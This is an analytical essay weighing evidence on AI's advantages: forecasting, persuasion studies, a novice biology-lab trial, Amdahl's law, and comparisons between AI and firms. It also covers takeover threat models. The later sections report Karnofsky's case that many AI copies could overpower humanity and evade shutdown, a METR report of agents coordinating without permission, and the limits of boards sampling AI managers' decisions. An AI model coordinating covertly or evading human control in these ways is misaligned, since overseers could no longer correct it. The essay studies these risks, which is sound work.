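Even a small edge over a market can be worth a lot if the winner keeps reinvesting. Hindustan Times reports that one of the developers behind the forecasting start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Someone who won 55 per cent of even-money bets, and staked a tenth of their money each time, would typically need about 2,200 bets to match that growth. The return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it is not typical. Another start-up, FutureSearch, had gained 6 per cent on $100,000 since June. Growth as fast as the Preseen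 developer's must also slow eventually, because only so many people will take the other side of a bet at a favourable price.

A small difference in accuracy can also look large when measured by how far ahead someone can forecast. In a 2015 study, superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. Nobody yet knows whether AI can extend that range, or how well it forecasts over several years. It may also be weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on these in a test about a year earlier, and that specialists still thought it trailed the best superforecasters.

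AI's clearest advantage in forecasting is its cost. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch's AI costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At $5 per forecast, $10,000 would buy 2,000 AI forecasts. Even if they were no more accurate, forecasts at that price would be practical for thousands of decisions that nobody would pay a human team to study.

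### Persuasion against debate champions

AI has a clearer lead over people in written persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with AI about an unrelated topic.

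The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
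| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 12.9 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but did not close it. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

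The advantage seems to have come mainly from quantity. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, whereas AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held AI to human speed and message length, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

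Tripling the number of claims raised AI's effect by about 4 points. If that pattern continued, another 4 points would require about 114 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or about eight a minute. Few people could take in that many, which suggests that the audience's attention limits persuasion even when the persuader can produce almost unlimited text.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio applies to the increase, not to the total. For example, if people gave 40 pence without persuasion, the totals would be about 61 and 47 pence, so a charity using AI would collect roughly 30 per cent more than one using canvassers.

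Most of the effect also faded. When researchers contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

A campaign could gain much more from the number of conversations AI can hold. A canvasser who spent 14 minutes on each could fit about 34 into an eight-hour day, while AI could hold thousands at once. The campaign would still have to find people willing to chat with an AI for that long, whereas the participants in these experiments had signed up for paid surveys. If rival campaigns all used equally good AI, much of the advantage might cancel out.

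The experiments are strong evidence that expert persuaders are not close to the limit of persuasion in text conversations. They are a poor test of Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction, because neither supporting a policy nor giving away part of £1 is much of a sacrifice. Their prediction about forecasting has held up better so far. But AI was well behind the professionals as recently as 2025, so its current level could be a ceiling, or it could keep improving.

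### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI advice may help much less when a task depends on manual skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone and the rest to use leading AI models as well. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 and no human guidance.

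Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI may have helped with individual steps. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

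So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It showed that AI did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out that AI helped. The models, now more than a year old, often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one task. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

Better AI answers might not be enough to teach sterile technique or how to judge whether cells look healthy, because these skills may be easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the participants who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells.

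If the three core tasks were independent and AI had made success at each 1.4 times as likely, completing all three would have been 2.7 times as likely. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made completing the whole sequence only 1.3 times as likely, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. One possible reason is that AI helped most with growing cells, which many people could do without it, and less with the steps that stopped nearly everyone.

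### How much thinking speed is worth

The slowest part of a job also limits how much AI can speed it up. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967. If a share p of a job runs s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job runs

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If 90 per cent of a job runs 100 times faster, the whole runs only about 9 times faster. Even if that 90 per cent took no time at all, the gain could not exceed tenfold.

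| Share of the job that speeds up | That part runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

If part of a job can't be sped up, the difference between two fast rivals also shrinks. Suppose one AI system thinks 100 times as fast as a person and another thinks 200 times as fast. If that part is a tenth of the job, the second system finishes only about 4 per cent faster than the first, instead of twice as fast.

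In experimental research, much of the time goes to waiting for results, which faster thinking does not shorten. Suppose a ten-week biology project spends four weeks on reading, planning and analysis and six weeks waiting for cells to grow. An AI that did the first part 100 times faster would finish the project in just over six weeks, and a rival twice as fast as that AI would finish only about three hours sooner. Good judgment could save far more time than extra speed. If the AI planned well enough to avoid half of the experiments, the project would take about three weeks. It could also run more experiments side by side if it had the equipment.

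Waiting for people also slows negotiation. If a negotiator spends one day in ten drafting offers and nine waiting for replies, instant drafting shortens the process from ten days to nine. AI on both sides could remove most of the waiting, but only if the people it represented let it agree to terms without consulting them. An AI negotiator can also conduct many negotiations at once, so it may get much more done in total even if each one takes almost as long as before.

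Thinking takes up nearly all the time in some tasks, such as proving theorems when a computer can check the proofs, playing computer games, and writing software that developers can test in seconds. A system that thinks twice as fast can finish these tasks in little more than half the time. High-frequency trading is an extreme case, where a lead of a few millionths of a second can decide who gets the profit.

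Making a forecast also involves little waiting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) estimates that AI can do in half an hour research that would take its author, who works with Preseen, a week. If that means a 40-hour week, AI is 80 times as fast. Learning from forecasts is slower, because a forecaster normally has to wait months to find out what happened. AI developers can avoid much of that wait by giving a system only the information available before some past event, scoring its forecast, changing its instructions and trying again. A person who already knows how an election turned out can't practise on it in this way, because they can't forget the result.

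## AI systems compared with human institutions

Companies and governments do things no individual could, such as building airliners or running a national health service. They also spend heavily on improving themselves and compete hard with one another, yet none has taken over the world. According to Gwern, Ramez Naam similarly argued that corporations would never bring about a singularity because they had not done so yet. If a large organisation counts as a superhuman intelligence, being more capable than any one person is not enough to dominate the world.

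### Grace's two objections

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction), Grace (2022) develops this objection in two ways. One is that people get most of their power from groups and accumulated culture, a point also commonly made in reply to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. An average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, while a Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Even within one society, geniuses live much like everyone else. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

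On this view, an AI system twice as intelligent as any person would not have technology twice as good. It could only buy a larger share of the technology available to everyone. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Grace thinks that people who expect a slightly superhuman system to outdo such a project are wrong by a factor of about 100,000. She allows for exceptions in fields such as mathematics, where progress can depend on a few outstanding people.

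Grace also objects that the standard argument for AI dominance proves too much. Its premises are that AI systems will pursue goals, that those goals will differ from humanity's, and that the systems will be capable enough to get their way. These premises are also roughly true of corporations, but few people expect corporations to end human control of the future. Perhaps corporations are safer because they consist of people, or because they are not intelligent or coherent enough. Grace replies that proponents of the argument must then state those reasons and show that they do not apply to AI.

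That is a fair demand, though corporations' record is not entirely reassuring. The East India Company, for example, conquered much of India.

### What firms cannot copy

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* discusses why the best companies do not take over one industry after another, even though some remain much more efficient than others for a long time. One possible reason is that companies cannot copy themselves faithfully. Evolution requires variation, selection and replication. Companies vary, and many fail, but a successful company's new division may have none of the qualities that made the company succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. Much of a company's character comes from its senior staff, who cannot be copied.

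Faithful copying can greatly increase how fast productivity grows. Suppose firms' productivity typically varies by 20 per cent around the average in each generation, and only the better half of firms leave successors. That half is about 16 per cent more productive than average. If successors inherit the whole advantage, average productivity more than quadruples in ten generations, compared with a rise of 17 per cent if they inherit only a tenth of it.

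Franchises are a partial exception. A restaurant chain can reproduce its menu, layout and procedures in thousands of branches because it can write them down, but its founders' judgement is harder to pass on.

Gwern points out that producing a world-champion Go player takes millions of children and at least 15 years of training, whereas anyone with the program AlphaZero can copy it to another computer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies this to whole companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*, though he is only 25 per cent sure that his description is roughly right. He imagines a company with AI in every job, from engineer to chief executive. It could make a thousand copies of its best engineer, or of an entire team that had worked well together.

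Large organisations also lose information on its way to the top. If each manager supervises eight people, a company of 200,000 needs about six layers of management. If each layer passes on 90 per cent of what matters, the chief executive hears 53 per cent of it. Employees may also put their own interests ahead of the company's, which economists call the principal-agent problem. Patel expects copies of a single AI manager to avoid both problems, because they would have the same aims and could share their knowledge directly.

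Copies could also share what they learned. If each of 1,000 employees has to make a mistake once before learning to avoid it, the mistake happens 1,000 times. Copies that pooled their experience would make it only once, and they would not resign and take their knowledge to a competitor.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because negotiating every task on the open market would cost too much. If coordinating work inside a firm becomes cheaper, companies should therefore grow larger. Patel doubts, however, that a single company would end up running the whole economy. One reason, which he takes from Branwen, is that a company's internal plans can stop matching reality, and profits and losses provide an outside check. Bankruptcy, the harshest of these checks, gives very little information, since it is a single result after perhaps billions of decisions, but it does not depend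 on the company's own assessment of its performance.

Exact copying also has drawbacks. Suppose a manager has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging a new situation. If 100 human managers judge it independently, about five will be wrong and the others may notice. If all 100 are copies of one AI system, there is a 5 per cent chance that every one of them is wrong. Shared aims help the owners only if the original system had the right aims. Patel himself expects a worse principal-agent problem between AI managers, who would know everything about the company, and shareholders, who would know almost nothing. Theft would also be more damaging, because a rival that steals the AI gets the entire workforce, while one that hires away a few engineers gets only what they know.

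### Strength in numbers

If power comes from groups, AI systems could gain it by forming groups of their own. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems no more intelligent than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He sets aside the question of why they would try.

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a developer with enough computers to train a system can then run a great many copies of it. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million, assuming that human-level AI arrives around 2036. That would be more than 1,000 times Google's workforce, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's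 working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more computers.

The result depends heavily on the size of the training run. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 500 septillion operations. If each copy needed the same 10¹⁴ operations a second, that much computation would run only about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the workforce of one large technology company.

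Grace agrees that numbers matter. She thinks AI systems only slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. She also describes a possible future in which AI at first does only a tiny fraction of the world's thinking, so people have decades to learn how to deal with its attempts to gain power.

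Karnofsky's argument is a good answer to the claim that only groups are powerful, but it does not show that a small edge is enough. Each AI worker might be no better than a person, but hundreds of millions of them following one plan would be an enormous advantage. The number of workers also overstates what they could do at first. Most people on the Manhattan Project built and operated factories, and extra thinkers could not have replaced them.

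The argument also requires the AI systems to cooperate. If rival companies and governments each have their own, the systems might keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if they sided with each other against people. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in which many of OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days without permission. It remains unknown whether systems from rival developers would cooperate too.

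### What companies have gained from AI

Fully automated companies are still hypothetical, but researchers can measure the effects of AI in ordinary companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for review. It did not limit the use of AI coding tools, so conditions were unusually favourable for raising output with AI.

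By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Developers submitted about 12 per cent more when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a 46 per cent increase to AI. Two alternative methods gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

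Randomised experiments give firmer evidence, but only for older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three company trials involving 4,867 developers and finds that an early coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent.

At the company studied by He and colleagues, human reviewers could not keep up with pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. On those figures, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the researchers could not measure the new code's value. AI also seemed to help less with old software.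 Developers' output rose by 44 per cent in newer codebases and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the gains further, from writing code to releasing finished software. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

| Stage | Output with AI tools, compared with output before |
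|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The figures for releases and commits are not fully comparable. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the researchers did not calculate the effect of the most autonomous tools on releases because those tools cannot release software themselves. Excluding those tools, commits rose by about 140 per cent instead of 180, which is still far more than the 30 per cent rise in releases.

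Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight in one step of production, the output of that step is

(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. Doubling both doubles output. This is a tighter limit than Amdahl's law, under which a job runs twice as fast if half of it takes no time at all.

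The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces. Many of the new apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to discover them. A software company with no human bottlenecks would still have to find customers.

AI has also been slow to affect company profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) drew on 1,719 survey responses from May and June 2026. Eight in ten respondents said that AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent reported any effect on their company's earnings, the same share as a year earlier, according to ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that large-scale use of AI agents was still uncommon. Even in IT, where it was most common,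 only 12 per cent of respondents said their organisations were expanding it. These figures are self-reported, and real gains may not show up in profits, since competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers.

The evidence supports Grace's view that in today's organisations, a large improvement at one task brings a much smaller improvement overall. It also suggests that a company that removed the human steps might release about 2.2 times as much software as one with the present bottlenecks, if AI raised output at every stage as much as it raised commits. This assumes the software would be just as good without people to check it, which nobody has shown.

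### Property, law, force and trust

A productive AI system does not become more powerful unless it can keep some of what it produces. AI systems generally cannot own property or sign contracts in their own name, so their earnings go to the people or companies that run them. Suppose a system earns 20 per cent a year on the resources it manages but keeps only a tenth of that return, while a company earns 5 per cent and keeps all of it. After 50 years, the AI's own resources have grown 2.7-fold and the company's more than 11-fold, even though the AI earned four times the company's rate of return.

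Grace separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that whoever has more power today will have an even larger share tomorrow. The second is that the more intelligent party will gain power relative to a rival, even if the rival starts with more of everything else. She knows of no good reason to believe either. If the first claim is true, it favours existing institutions over a newly built AI system.

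Governments also have police forces and armies, and the owner of a data centre can switch it off. Karnofsky expects that a large population of AI systems could eventually get around these controls, for example with help from people who owned property on their behalf. He also expects companies and armed forces to put AI in charge of more of their own equipment because it would be useful. He admits the details are speculative. On his account, some institutions would already have given AI systems access, so the systems would not have to overcome every institution from outside.

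Lack of trust is another disadvantage for AI. Suppose an AI system does a job 10 per cent better than a person but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing damage worth 200 times the value of the job. The expected damage is 20 per cent of the job's value, so the employer would do better to choose the person. Grace points out that uncertainty has a similar effect, since an employer who cannot verify that a system is safe has a reason not to use it, even if it is safe.

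A good record can build trust, and AI systems could acquire one quickly. An employer who wants to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 jobs needs to see about 3,000 jobs without a failure. One person could take years to do that many, but 3,000 copies of an AI system could do them in a day. But success at routine jobs is weak evidence of how a system would behave in an unusual situation, or when it had much more to gain by acting against its owners.

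Institutions may also hand over responsibility before they have such evidence. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated reviews became more common than human ones within months of the new productivity target. Software developers can usually undo a bad change, so automating their reviews is less risky than giving AI control of weapons or a power grid. But competitive pressure could lead to similar decisions in those areas.

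### People equipped with AI

Institutions can use AI too, so comparing AI systems with unaided people is often misleading. Grace gives the example of an AI agent that makes art much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 who used AI tools. If people always have access to tools about as good as the best agents, the agents may never gain an overwhelming advantage in important work.

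Grace gives three reasons why an agent might still do better. There may be no equivalent tool. An agent can take the final goal into account at every step, whereas a tool handles only part of the job. An agent also loses no time passing work back and forth to a person. She expects this delay to matter mostly for short, quick tasks. For example, someone good at mental arithmetic may save money at the supermarket but has little advantage in choosing a mortgage, because anyone can take the time to use a calculator.

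If an AI system works on a design for 30 days and a person spends one day checking it, the check lengthens the job by only 3 per cent. If the AI finishes a task in one minute and the person needs an hour to check it, the job takes 61 times as long as it would unchecked. People using AI can therefore keep up much more easily in large, slow projects than in trading or cyber defence. As AI gets faster, more kinds of work will resemble the second case unless people also find faster ways to check the results.

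Gwern notes that by 2018, teams of people and programs had no advantage over programs alone in chess or Go. A person with a chess engine can still play as well as the engine, but only by following its advice. If human judgement also stopped improving business results, a company might keep up with an automated competitor by letting AI make most of its decisions, while people remained formally in charge.

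*Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the next 15 years, describes companies run by AI. The first ones without human workers are mostly gimmicks, but many businesses later have AI in every management job and people on the board of directors. The board keeps its legal authority but cannot follow everything the managers do.

Suppose the AI managers make 10,000 decisions a day and the board checks ten of them at random. If 1 per cent of the decisions are harmful, the board has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one within a month. But if the managers make a single disastrous decision, the board has only a one in 1,000 chance of catching it that day.
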